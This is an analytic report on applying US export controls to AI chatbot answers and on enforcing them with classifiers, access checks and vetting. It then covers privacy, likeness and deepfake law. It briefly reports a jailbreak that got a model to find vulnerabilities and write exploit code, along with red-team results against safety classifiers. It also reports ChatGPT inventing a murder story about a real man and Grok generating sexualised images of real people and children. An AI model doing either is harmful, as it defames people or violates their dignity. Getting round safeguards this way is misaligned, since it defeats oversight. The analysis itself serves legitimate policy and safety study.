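The argument depends on what the model does with its sources. For example, three published papers on a coating for turbine blades might separately give the ingredients, a range of oven temperatures and some test results. If a model quotes all three, the user receives only published information. If it uses them to calculate an oven temperature that appears in none of them, that temperature has not been published.

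The difficult case is a model that picks one recipe from the thousands that the papers allow. Every ingredient and temperature is public, but knowing which combination works may be the valuable part, as it can be for a trade secret. It is unclear under the EAR whether such a selection counts as published. Controlling the answer would achieve little if any competent engineer could make the same choice after an afternoon in a library. The institute's view is much more convincing when finding the recipe would normally take a year of experiments, provided the model's choice is right.

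A provider could violate the ITAR even if an answer contains only public facts. Lexaris includes the text of another ITAR section, which requires State Department approval for agreements to provide defence services even when all the information used is in the public domain. People remain free to share the facts, but not to give tailored help without approval. An American consultant who uses public manuals to help a foreign air force repair its missiles needs approval, and a chatbot that diagnoses the same fault step by step gives much the same help. It is uncertain whether the State Department would treat an automated answer as assistance from the provider. If it did, the provider could not defend such tailored answers by showing that the information was public.

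The provider could also argue that a public chatbot's answers are published, since anyone can ask for them. The institute disagrees because the model writes each answer for one recipient. The institute has the better reading of the EAR, because the regulations exempt technology that "has been made available" to the public, and an answer that nobody has requested has not yet been made available. The provider's reading would also let a company escape the rules by giving the whole world access to a model that designs weapons.

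An American user could lawfully receive an answer containing EAR technology and post it on an open website. The technology would then count as published, so the same model could give it to users abroad without a licence. Posting ITAR technical data would not have this effect, and could itself be an illegal export.

### Does free speech protect the answer?

A licence requirement makes people get the government's permission before communicating, which American courts usually regard with suspicion. Mark and Scher (2025) write in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* that the First Amendment may give model outputs some protection.

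The closest precedents are challenges that researchers brought in the 1990s to export controls on encryption code. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled in *Bernstein* that the controls were an unlawful restraint on speech. The court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed the rules, so the court never gave a final answer. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but left open whether the controls were valid.

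The government has fared better in court when defending export controls on weapons data. In *United States v. Chi Mak* (2012), an appeals court upheld the conviction of an engineer who had tried to send technical data about naval technology to China, and rejected his First Amendment challenge to the arms rules. *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978) also upheld the controls, but read them narrowly to cover only technical data significantly related to a listed military item. If the data also had peaceful uses, the exporter had to know or have reason to know of the prohibited use.

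These cases involved people who chose what to send. A provider might say that it has less to do with the content of its model's answers, which weakens its own free speech argument, but its users also have an interest in receiving information. A free speech objection is unlikely to protect an unpublished process for making a missile part. It would be much stronger against a rule so broad or vague that providers had to stop answering ordinary questions about chemistry or aircraft.

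### One answer, three readers

Suppose three people ask a chatbot how to seal the housing of a naval radar against salt water, and all receive the same answer, which contains an unpublished manufacturing step. One is a US citizen in Texas, and another is a Canadian in Toronto. The third is a French citizen, formerly a Chinese citizen, who works for a company in California on a temporary visa. The table shows how the law would treat each reader if the institute's argument is correct. The result depends partly on whether the radar is on the State Department's list or the Commerce Department's.

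| Reader | Radar under the ITAR | Radar under the EAR |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen in Texas | Not an export | Not an export |
| Canadian in Toronto | Export to Canada, which needs a licence unless an exemption applies | Export to Canada, which often needs no licence |
| French employee in California | Deemed export to France and China | Deemed export to France |

The ITAR have a limited exemption for Canada. The exclusions listed in GovInfo (2021) include classified items, items on an international list of missile technology, and technical data about any excluded item. The exemption is mainly for Canadian government bodies and registered companies, so a private individual in Toronto probably couldn't rely on it.

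The French employee's former Chinese citizenship is decisive under the ITAR, because the United States has an arms embargo on China and the State Department would almost certainly refuse a licence. Under the EAR, Commerce would consider only the employee's French citizenship. BIS's *Deemed Exports* confirms that permanent residents are exempt from the deemed export rule, so if the employee had a green card, the model's answer would be as lawful as the one in Texas.

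Location matters for the citizen too. If she read the answer on a business trip to Mexico, the provider would have sent it out of the United States and would need an exemption or a licence. If she emailed it from Texas to a colleague in Toronto, she would be the exporter of that email.

The provider also has to work out which list the radar is on. A company that is unsure can ask the State Department, which decides case by case and may consult other agencies, but this takes much longer than the seconds a chatbot user expects to wait. Under the rules in the Federal Register (2022), the department gives a preliminary response within 10 working days, and a company that has no final decision after 45 days can ask for faster processing.

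### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence.

The government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers who, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model, whether they were abroad or in the United States. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.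 Its other models remained available.

The order came as an "is informed" letter, in which BIS tells a particular company that it needs a licence for something the general rules might allow. CSET's *Don't Forget the Catch-All Basics* explains that a company can't go ahead once BIS has informed it of a prohibited use or user, even if the item would otherwise need no licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is an EAR provision that BIS can use when it sees a risk of an item reaching a foreign military-intelligence user.

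The reasons for the order are disputed. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that a security researcher who had seen the underlying work called it defensive research and rejected the word "jailbreak". According to another report, based on a single source, officials were partly worried that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That concern would fit the military-intelligence provision better than Amazon's findings do, but Anthropic said the government had never raised it.

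Anthropic also tested whether Fable 5 had revealed anything unusual. Several less capable models, including Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so others could check the result.

While the order was in force, Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government over the loss of access. Anthropic negotiated instead, and on 26 June the government let it restore Mythos 5 to a limited set of US organisations. In a letter quoted in *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited the talks with "significant progress". On 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the reported technique, the department lifted the controls on both models.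 Customers regained Fable 5 the next day, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) counted 18 days since the order had taken it away.

Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models for testing, faster reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. An executive order of 2 June had just set up a voluntary scheme for reviewing advanced models before release. HSF Kramer questions how voluntary that scheme is if a company that stays out could receive a letter like the one Anthropic received.

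### Controlling a model and controlling an answer

The June directive is weak evidence for the Law Reform Institute's argument, because it restricted access to two models without deciding whether any answer was technical data or technology. While it was in force, a Canadian could not use Fable 5 even to write a birthday poem, which no control list covers. They could still ask Opus 4.8 about the naval radar, and if the answer revealed the unpublished manufacturing step, the ordinary rules might have required a licence. Lifting the directive restored access to Fable 5 but did not license anything the model might write.

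The export is easier to identify when the provider sends a particular answer. Hoefer points out that the rules suit the transfer of an identifiable item, such as a file, but fit awkwardly with a service that anyone can call at any time. The government could regard the export as the model's weights, each calculation the model performs, or its general capability. This uncertainty matters little for the radar answer, because the text itself is the item.

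Hoefer also distinguishes two tests that officials might apply to a model. They could control it only if it adds to what an adversary can already do, or they could apply a broader test and control it for having a dangerous capability, even if other models have the same one. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models supports the narrower test. Hoefer finds the broader test harder to dismiss than its critics admit, since it is easier to administer and nobody can take back a capability after it has spread.

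The fact that another model could give the same answer is less useful for deciding whether an individual answer is controlled. The EAR exempt published information, but they don't exempt information just because a competitor's chatbot would also reveal it. BIS can relax controls when foreign suppliers offer a comparable item, but it does so item by item, and a provider can't claim that exemption on its own by showing that a foreign model such as Kimi gives the same answer.

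### Have the agencies explained how the rules apply?

When the Law Reform Institute made its argument in December 2025, neither the State Department nor the Commerce Department had issued authoritative guidance on model outputs. The institute asked them to focus on the most sensitive technologies and allow more flexibility for others, because no provider can promise that every answer will comply.

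The EAR already contain such a rule for encryption software. Putting some of this software online where people abroad can download it counts as an export unless the person who posts it takes adequate precautions. For certain products, these include screening out foreign government addresses, warning recipients about export controls and having them confirm that the software is not for government use. A similar rule for chatbots would tell providers which precautions are enough. It would be harder to write because a chatbot provider, unlike a company that posts software, doesn't know in advance exactly what it will release.

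Commerce's main AI rule since the directive is meant to stop companies from training advanced models on chips they can't legally buy. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which the department scheduled for publication on 19 November, restricts exports of advanced chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. A Chinese engineer who asks an American chatbot one question uses very little computing power, so the restriction on data centres has little bearing on what the chatbot may reveal.

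The same rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which Commerce had never enforced. The earlier rule would have extended export controls to the weights of some advanced models. It would not have settled whether a model's answers are controlled, because a person can get a great deal of information from a model without possessing its weights.

### European and Chinese rules

European countries also control technical information. *Regulating transfers of AI algorithms, training data and models*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, explains that control lists cover military and dual-use items that meet specific technical specifications. Under the EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use goods, exporting includes sending listed technology electronically to someone outside the EU or making it available to them online. But the EU has no general equivalent of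 the deemed export. A German provider could usually answer an Indian engineer in Munich without a licence, but might need one to send the same answer to Mumbai.

Azman's *Owning the Code, Losing Control* explains that, under British rules, an AI system may also need an export licence if the exporter knows or suspects that its outputs could support weapons of mass destruction. A provider could therefore need a licence because of a customer's plans, even if the model had no listed technical feature.

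China's Export Control Law of 2020 covers technical data as well as goods. It applies to transfers abroad and also when Chinese citizens or companies provide controlled items to foreigners, a rule that resembles the American deemed export rule. China also restricts the export of some AI technology, including certain recommendation algorithms, but those restrictions protect the technology behind a product rather than the facts in its answers.

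The Law Reform Institute warns that strict American rules could put US providers at a disadvantage, because Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot operate without comparable restrictions. China's written law is also broad, so the difference seems to lie more in enforcement than in the rules themselves. Both companies also release models that people can download and run on their own computers, which lets a user ask about the naval radar without any provider sending the answer across a border.

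## Can classifiers and access checks enforce export controls?

To keep the naval radar answer from becoming an illegal export, a provider would have to check the answer's subject and who will read it. Developers have built classifiers that recognise a few dangerous subjects and have published detailed tests of those classifiers, but they have had much less reason to find out who their users are.

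### How to build a topic classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds classifiers from a written policy that lists forbidden and permitted topics. The policy for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring or making the chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts most tightly. It also forbids advice on getting round export controls on chemical agents and related equipment. Permitted topics include school chemistry, common medicines and cleaning products.

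A language model then writes example prompts and answers for each topic. Other steps translate, paraphrase and otherwise vary these examples, so that the classifier learns to recognize the subject rather than particular words. The researchers add harmless prompts from contractors, then train a small language model to tell the forbidden examples from the permitted ones. Including permitted topics improved the classifiers' detection of attacks by over 40%, because it taught them the boundary between permitted and forbidden content.

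The system uses two classifiers. One reads the user's prompt, and the other reads the answer as the main model writes it, estimating after every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If either score passes its threshold, the system blocks the exchange. To set the thresholds, the researchers tried many combinations and kept the one that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on false alarms. One limit was that the classifiers could block at most an extra 0.5% of a public collection of longer conversations.

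Stopping an answer halfway may be too late under export rules, because the user has already received the first half. As with accusations, the provider would have to hold the text back until the check finishes.

### What the tests found

Sharma and colleagues tested the chemical weapons classifiers on prompts written to get past the safeguards in ways the training examples had not covered. The protected system refused over 95% of them, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, whereas an earlier prototype had blocked about 44% of traffic. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

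The successor that Cunningham and colleagues describe covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It evaluates each answer together with its prompt, and only about 5.5% of traffic reaches its second stage. It needs roughly a fortieth of the computing power of a single classifier applied to everything. In about 1,736 hours of attacks, testers found one serious weakness, but no method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions.

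The successor flagged 0.05% of real traffic. Some of those flags may have been correct, so it wrongly flagged at most 0.05% of that traffic. As with any filter in live use, nobody knows how many harmful exchanges it missed.

Anthropic also built a nuclear weapons classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for the nuclear stockpile. According to Anthropic, NNSA staff tested its models for a year, then gave it a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared with the company. On synthetic prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful ones, wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

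Those three figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful, a far higher share than in real traffic. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* says the test used more than 300 prompts. If the total was close to 300, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless prompts would still have about a 9% chance of flagging none of those 80, so the test can't show that the false-positive rate is very low.

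In real traffic, the classifier raised false alarms when events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, flagging some conversations that were only about the news. A second step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

### The control lists cover whole industries

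These classifiers cover a few types of weapons. The State Department's Munitions List has 21 categories, including aircraft, submarines and spacecraft. The Commerce Department's list has ten more, such as electronics, lasers and marine equipment.

If each of those 31 categories needed its own classifier, each classifier flagged 0.05% of answers, and the flags never overlapped, together they would flag about 1.6% of answers, or 155,000 out of every 10 million. The real figure would probably be higher, because engineers and students often ask lawful questions about aircraft and electronics, whereas few people have a lawful reason to ask anything that resembles a request for a nerve agent.

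Classifiers also make more mistakes on expert material, which probably includes most controlled technical information. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general exam, but 26% of those in a graduate-level science set. They also blocked 3.4% of ordinary users' chemistry conversations, in addition to the 3.6% that the model itself had refused. Larger classifiers made fewer of these errors at the same detection rate, so current ones may do better.

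But a more capable classifier would still have to apply the details of the lists. Whether a machine tool is on the Commerce Department's list can depend on how precisely it positions the cutter, so two answers about the same kind of tool could differ by a single number and only one of them be controlled. Just Security notes that an expert usually needs hours to compare technical details with the regulations.

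Training data would also be a problem, because a developer would need realistic examples to teach a classifier what controlled missile technology looks like, and some of those examples might themselves be controlled. The NNSA project suggests a way around this, since the agency supplied warning signs without sharing its classified information. The State and Commerce Departments could do the same for a few of the most sensitive technologies. A provider that tried to cover all 31 categories without such help would block far too many lawful answers.

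### What a topic classifier cannot decide

Even a perfect topic classifier would give the radar answer the same score for a US citizen in Texas and a Canadian in Toronto, because the text of the answer doesn't show who is reading it or where. The prompt is little better, because a user can falsely claim to be an American engineer.

The classifier also can't determine whether someone has already published the manufacturing step. The provider could search for it, much as a source check looks for evidence of a conviction. If the step is on an open website, it is probably exempt under the Commerce Department's rules, but it may not be under the State Department's. If the search finds nothing, the step could still be in a library book that nobody has scanned.

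A provider could use this search to release some flagged answers. If the classifier flags an answer about a sensor on the Commerce Department's list, but every technical detail in the answer appears on one public page, the system could deliver it with a link to that page. The system would hold back an answer that combines details from several pages into a new design.

### Checking location and nationality

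An internet address gives a user's rough location, so a provider can easily refuse connections from countries under an arms embargo. This stops careless users, but anyone can appear to be elsewhere by using a virtual private network (VPN), which sends traffic through a computer in another country. The provider also can't tell the nationality of users inside the United States from their location.

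A passport check is harder to evade but has its own gaps. The table shows what each check would reveal about three readers of the radar answer.

| Check | US citizen on a trip to Mexico | Canadian in Toronto | French citizen in California, formerly Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet address | Shows that she is abroad | Shows that he is abroad | Shows nothing unusual |
| Passport | Clears her, although she is abroad | Shows that he is Canadian | Shows French citizenship but not the earlier Chinese citizenship |
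| Both | Shows a US citizen abroad | Shows a Canadian in Canada | Shows a deemed export to France but not to China |

The missing Chinese citizenship matters if the radar is on the Munitions List. The provider could ask about past citizenships, but it would have to trust the answer.

A simpler approach is to ask only whether someone in the United States is exempt from the deemed export rules. A US passport or green card is enough to show that, whatever citizenship the person held before. Refugees and other protected people would need different documents. This approach works for a product sold to American defence contractors, but the provider of a chatbot with users worldwide would have to refuse most of them or find out which country's rules apply to each.

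Checking everyone would also mean collecting millions of identity documents, which criminals would want to steal. The provider could reduce that risk by asking for documents only when a classifier flags an answer on a controlled subject, so most users would never be asked. This approach fits the Commerce Department's older guidance. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009 to 2014, that treat remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules if no technology or source code is transferred. On that view, giving a foreign engineer an account isn't an export, though giving the engineer the radar answer could be.

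The June 2026 directive departed from that guidance by controlling access to the models themselves. Anthropic's failure to block only foreign users within 90 minutes is weak evidence that nationality checks are impossible, since a provider with several months could build them. Mayer Brown also mentions the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would authorise the Commerce Department to regulate remote access. If Congress passes it, providers may need to check some users before letting them log in.

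### Access for vetted users

Developers can also offer some capabilities only to organisations they have approved. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one such arrangement. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has the stricter safeguards, while organisations with beneficial uses in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through two verification programmes.

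Vetting reduces the number of lawful answers that a provider blocks. A hospital researcher who needs detailed answers about a virus can apply for access, and the provider can keep stricter filters for everyone else. But approving an organisation's purpose doesn't replace an export licence. The provider would still need a licence or an exemption to send the radar answer to a French company that had passed the vetting.

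A programme designed for export controls could make better use of the customer's knowledge of its employees. An American aerospace company already has to know which employees may see controlled drawings, so it could give model accounts only to them. The provider could require this by contract and audit it. Greenberg Traurig advises both AI developers and their customers to consider internal controls on users' nationality. The provider would not have to assess users' nationality itself, but it would depend on the customer's records being accurate.

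Mayer Brown reports that when the government let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again in June, it also exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's from the licence requirement. So officials can reconcile vetting with nationality restrictions when they choose the organisations themselves, but a provider can't grant such an exemption on its own.

Vetting is hardest on people without institutional backing. A student, an independent researcher or a two-person company may have a lawful reason to ask about radar housings, but would find it much harder than a defence contractor to pass.

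### Logs and technology control plans

Logs may be the only record of an export, though they can't undo it. Just Security points out that a foreign adversary who prompts a public model leaves little evidence that outsiders could find, whereas a shipment or an email can leave a trail. With logs, the provider can notice that one account has asked about every part of the same missile over several weeks, even if no single answer looked serious. It can then close the account and report the exports to the government, and reporting them may reduce a penalty.

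The log contains the same controlled information as the answers, so the provider would have to restrict which employees can open flagged entries.

Access checks are more practical inside an AI company because it knows who its employees are. It could adopt a technology control plan like those of universities and defence contractors. Just Security recommends staff screening, logging of all use of internal models, computer and building security, training and regular audits.

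However, those plans usually protect a known set of drawings or files that a small team needs. An internal model can produce controlled information in reply to anyone, and a lab's staff may use it all day for ordinary work. A lab could keep the topic classifiers on for most employees and remove them only for people authorised to test dangerous subjects. It would also have to avoid turning the plan into a hiring rule, because US law restricts discrimination by citizenship.

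### Discoveries that are on no list

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement on 5 December that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

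Although the statement doesn't mention export controls, it is relevant because a filter that compares answers with known dangerous text would have let the first description of the weaknesses through. No reference list could have contained them before the researchers found them.

A topic classifier can cover discoveries nobody has made yet, because it detects a subject. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are strengthening safeguards to prevent their models, including internal ones, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A written policy could describe that topic without describing any particular attack.

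But such a classifier could easily block published research as well. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affects systems in use. A student's question about the HAWK attack may look similar to a request that would lead a model to the withheld weaknesses. Adding the withheld findings to a reference list would help the filter distinguish the two, but it would also put dangerous secrets in a system that runs on every answer. As with trade secrets, the filter's refusals could then give clues to what the list contains.

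Overblocking could also weaken security. Cryptographers test an algorithm by trying to break it, and the companies acknowledge that systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". A model that refused to discuss attacks would be of little use to people who repair weak systems. Vetted access suits this work because the provider can approve cryptographers without having to recognise every legitimate question.

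### The cost of blocking too much

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the company tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively at launch, so they sometimes caught harmless requests. They intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Three days later, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledged that many users had complained the safeguards were too broad.

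When the safeguards intervene, the system sends the request to a weaker model, so the user still gets an answer. This makes sense for cybersecurity if the weaker model is less able to help with an attack. It is less useful for export controls, because the weaker model's answer may also be export-controlled. The Law Reform Institute obtained probable technical data from models that were public in 2025, and many of today's weaker models are more capable than those.

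A better fallback for the radar question would be a general answer, which the arms rules allow. The system could explain how salt water damages seals and leave out the manufacturing step. The engineer in Texas would lose some detail that she could lawfully receive, but she would learn more than from a refusal.

Comparable foreign models weaken the case for strict blocking. If American chatbots refuse questions about the radar while a Chinese model answers them, foreign users can switch, and American users lose a useful tool. An American provider also has no logs of what people ask a foreign model, especially one they run on their own computers. Just Security argues that the government should consider such models when it assesses whether an American model's answers threaten national security.

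That argument depends on how good the foreign answers are. A model that gives the wrong sealing temperature is no substitute for one that gives the right one, so someone would need to test both on the same questions. The result could change with the next release. For now, the comparison is a good reason to concentrate on technologies that foreign models handle badly, but it doesn't excuse a provider from the existing rules.

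### Do export rules get in the way of safety testing?

To test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, experts have to try to get dangerous answers from it. Some of the best experts aren't American. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) argue in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that the deemed export rules can therefore obstruct the tests that make models safer. An American tester may need a licence to share controlled results with a British colleague in California.

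Getting a licence can take a month or more, while AI companies try to finish their tests in weeks. A company can therefore delay its model, exclude foreign experts or risk breaking the law. OpenAI raised the same problem in October 2025, when it asked the White House for general permission to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without applying for individual licences.

Some testers face a smaller obstacle than this suggests. Under the Commerce Department's rules, companies can share certain biological technologies without a licence with people from the 43 countries in the Australia Group, which cooperate against the spread of chemical and biological weapons. That covers many experts from Canada, Britain and the European Union. The Commerce and State Departments can also issue licences that last several years and cover repeated exchanges with named people. The rules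 are much stricter for information about biological agents designed or modified for military use. The State Department's exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia don't cover this information.

Bloomfield and colleagues also recognise that export rules give companies a reason to test their models. A company that could be liable if its chatbot gives out controlled biological information should want to know before release whether the model can produce any. Abolishing the rules for model outputs would remove that incentive.

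One proposal is a narrow exception that would let approved organisations test models with foreign specialists from low-risk countries. Those organisations would have to screen staff, keep records for the government and accept audits. This is a reasonable compromise, because a company can't measure a classifier's detection rate without examples of the answers it should catch. The main risk is that a tester learns something dangerous, but the testers are usually experts already, and the exception wouldn't give the public access to anything.

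It is also unclear whether testing by Americans could break Commerce Department rules, which forbid US persons anywhere in the world to provide services that they know may assist the development of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues think good-faith testing shouldn't count as such a service, but some researchers may avoid the work until the department confirms this.

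## Do filters work for personal data, likeness and trade marks?

A provider can use matching to catch some unlawful outputs involving personal data, a person's likeness or a trade mark, because identity numbers have fixed formats, known photographs have digital fingerprints, and trade marks appear in public registers. But the same laws also cover outputs that matching can miss, such as a false statement about someone's life, a newly generated picture of them, or a logo that is lawful on one product but infringing on another.

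### Personal data and the duty of accuracy

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable living person. Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate, and organisations must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Article 17 also lets people have their data erased in some circumstances, such as when an organisation had no legal basis for using it. This right has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression.

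Unlike defamation law, the duty of accuracy covers errors that harm nobody's reputation, and it applies even if only the person concerned sees them. noyb (2025), a privacy group in Vienna, relied on this duty in a complaint to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. When someone asked ChatGPT who Holmen was, the answer was a made-up story that he had murdered two of his children and tried to murder the third. The story also included true details, such as his home town.

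The group wants OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune its model to stop such errors. Ireland's regulator took over the case in June 2025, and noyb still listed it as pending 20 months after filing. In an earlier complaint, from 2024, the group said that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. OpenAI had offered only to block answers about that person, because it could not correct the date.

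The law is unsettled on how accurate a chatbot must be. The GDPR judges accuracy by the purpose for which an organisation uses the data, so a provider could argue that its model generates probable text and warns users about mistakes. The group replies that a small disclaimer does not excuse spreading false information, according to a report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The provider's argument is reasonable for a chatbot that writes fiction, but weak for one that people use to look up facts. Breaches of the GDPR can lead to fines of up to 4% of worldwide annual turnover.

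A pattern filter searches for text with a known format. The table shows how little that reveals about most personal data.

| Output | What a pattern filter finds | What it would also need to know |
|---|---|---|
| An 11-digit identity number | The format | Whose number it is, and whether the user may have it |
| "She was born on 4 May 1971" | A date | Her real date of birth |
| "He murdered two of his children" | Nothing with a fixed format | Whether it is true |
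| "She probably has diabetes", inferred from a shopping list | Perhaps a medical term | Whether the inference is right, and why the user wants it |

Filters can easily find identity numbers because many have built-in checks. In a Norwegian number, the first six digits are a date of birth and the last two come from a formula applied to the other nine. About 3.7% of random six-digit strings are valid dates, and about 0.8% of random numbers have the right final digits, so only about 3 in 10,000 random 11-digit numbers pass both tests. If 100,000 of a provider's answers each contained some other 11-digit number, such as an order number, a filter using these tests would wrongly flag about 30. Even when a filter correctly finds an identity number, the answer may be lawful, for example when a user asks for help filling in her own tax form.

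Personal facts that a model infers are much harder for a filter to detect. In 2023, researchers at ETH Zurich gave GPT-4 comments by Reddit users and asked it to infer facts such as where they lived and what they earned. Its first guess was right in up to 85% of cases. One clue was a mention of a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre associated with Melbourne. A filter that checked the model's answer would find only a city's name, and blocking all city names would stop the chatbot from answering many ordinary questions.

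A provider can also keep a list of people who have asked for erasure and block their names, but this causes the same problems as it did for Brian Hood and his namesakes. The list would also be a sensitive record of people who wanted privacy. Removing the information from the model by unlearning is unreliable.

### Publicity rights and sexual deepfakes

Many American states give people a right of publicity, which lets them stop others from using their name, face or voice commercially without permission. News reporting, commentary and some artistic uses are usually lawful, so a filter that recognised an actor's face would still need information about whether the picture was for a review or an advertisement.

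An advertisement can also break the law without showing anyone's face, in which case face matching would not catch it. In *White v. Samsung* (1992), a federal appeals court let the game-show host Vanna White sue over an advertisement in which a robot in a blonde wig turned letters on a board like the one on her show.

Sexual deepfakes (realistic fake sexual images or videos of real people) are illegal in more situations. The US *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish certain intimate images of identifiable people, including a "digital forgery", meaning a computer-made image that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one. If the image shows an adult, prosecutors must prove that the person did not consent to publication and that the publisher caused or intended harm by publishing it. The maximum sentence is two years, or three if the image shows a minor.

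A chatbot that generates such an image privately may not have published it. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) notes that the Act doesn't define "publish", and that a court could decide that sending an image to one person doesn't count as publishing it.

The Act also requires platforms that mainly host users' content to remove a reported image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove "known identical copies". The Federal Trade Commission has enforced these rules since 19 May 2026, according to Techopedia. The rules mention intimate images but not digital forgeries, so the Congressional Research Service thinks a court could limit the rules to real photographs. The broader reading, which includes forgeries, is more convincing because the Act defines a digital forgery as a type of intimate image.

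Platforms have a strong incentive to remove too much, because a person can start the removal process with a signed statement and the Act protects a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith. Excessive removal is easier to accept for intimate images than for accusations of crime, since the public rarely loses important information when a platform removes a nude picture.

### Matching known images

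Hash matching suits the duty to remove identical copies. Changing one pixel completely changes an ordinary cryptographic hash, so platforms usually use perceptual hashes, which are similar for similar pictures. One simple method shrinks a picture to eight rows of nine grey squares and records whether each square is brighter than the next one in its row, which gives 64 ones and zeros. Resizing the picture changes few of them, while two unrelated pictures differ in about half. A platform might treat a difference of ten or fewer as a match.

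Sharing hashes is safer for photographs than for trade secrets, because nobody can recover a photograph from its hash by trying 12,060 versions. A victim can calculate the hash on her own phone and share it without sending the photograph.

Hash matching works only for pictures that someone has already listed. In late 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in ordinary photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* describes a woman who says she posted a photo on 1 January 2026 and that Grok published at least six altered images of her over the next two days. None of these images could have been listed before Grok generated it, and a hash of the first might not have matched the others.

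The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok created and posted about 3 million sexualised images around the turn of the year, including 23,000 of children. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) adds that almost 30% of the images of children that the group found were still on X at least a week after someone flagged them. These figures show the scale of the problem and how slowly X removed flagged images, but they don't give a detection rate because they leave out the requests that Grok's safeguards blocked.

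### Recognising faces and recording consent

Face matching can recognise a person in a new picture. A model converts each face into a list of numbers, and two photographs of the same person give similar lists. A provider could store the lists for people who don't want their pictures altered, and check each uploaded photo against those lists.

A longer list of registered people produces more false matches. If a system confuses two different people once in a million comparisons, a list of 100,000 people would wrongly match nearly 10% of people who aren't on it. The provider would also have to store sensitive biometric data, and most victims would never have thought to register.

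With a consent list, the system alters a real person's picture only if that person has agreed. When OpenAI launched its Sora video app in 2025, users could record themselves and choose who could put them in videos. The list has to show what each person agreed to, because under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, agreeing to the creation of an intimate image doesn't count as agreeing to its publication.

Dozens of American attorneys general asked xAI, Grok's developer, for a simpler control. Their letter asked that all X users be able to decide whether Grok may edit their content, according to the DC Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood*. X knows which account posted a photo, so it could apply this choice without recognising faces. But someone could save the photo and upload it again, and the control wouldn't help people who don't use X. One plaintiff in the case KQED describes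 is not alleged to be an X user, and says her father used Grok to alter images of her as a minor.

A provider can avoid lists by refusing to generate sexual images from photographs of real people. One classifier would check whether the upload shows a real person, and another would check whether the output is sexual. This would block some lawful images, such as those an adult makes of herself, but the user loses little. Consent is irrelevant for sexual images of children, so the system doesn't need to check for it.

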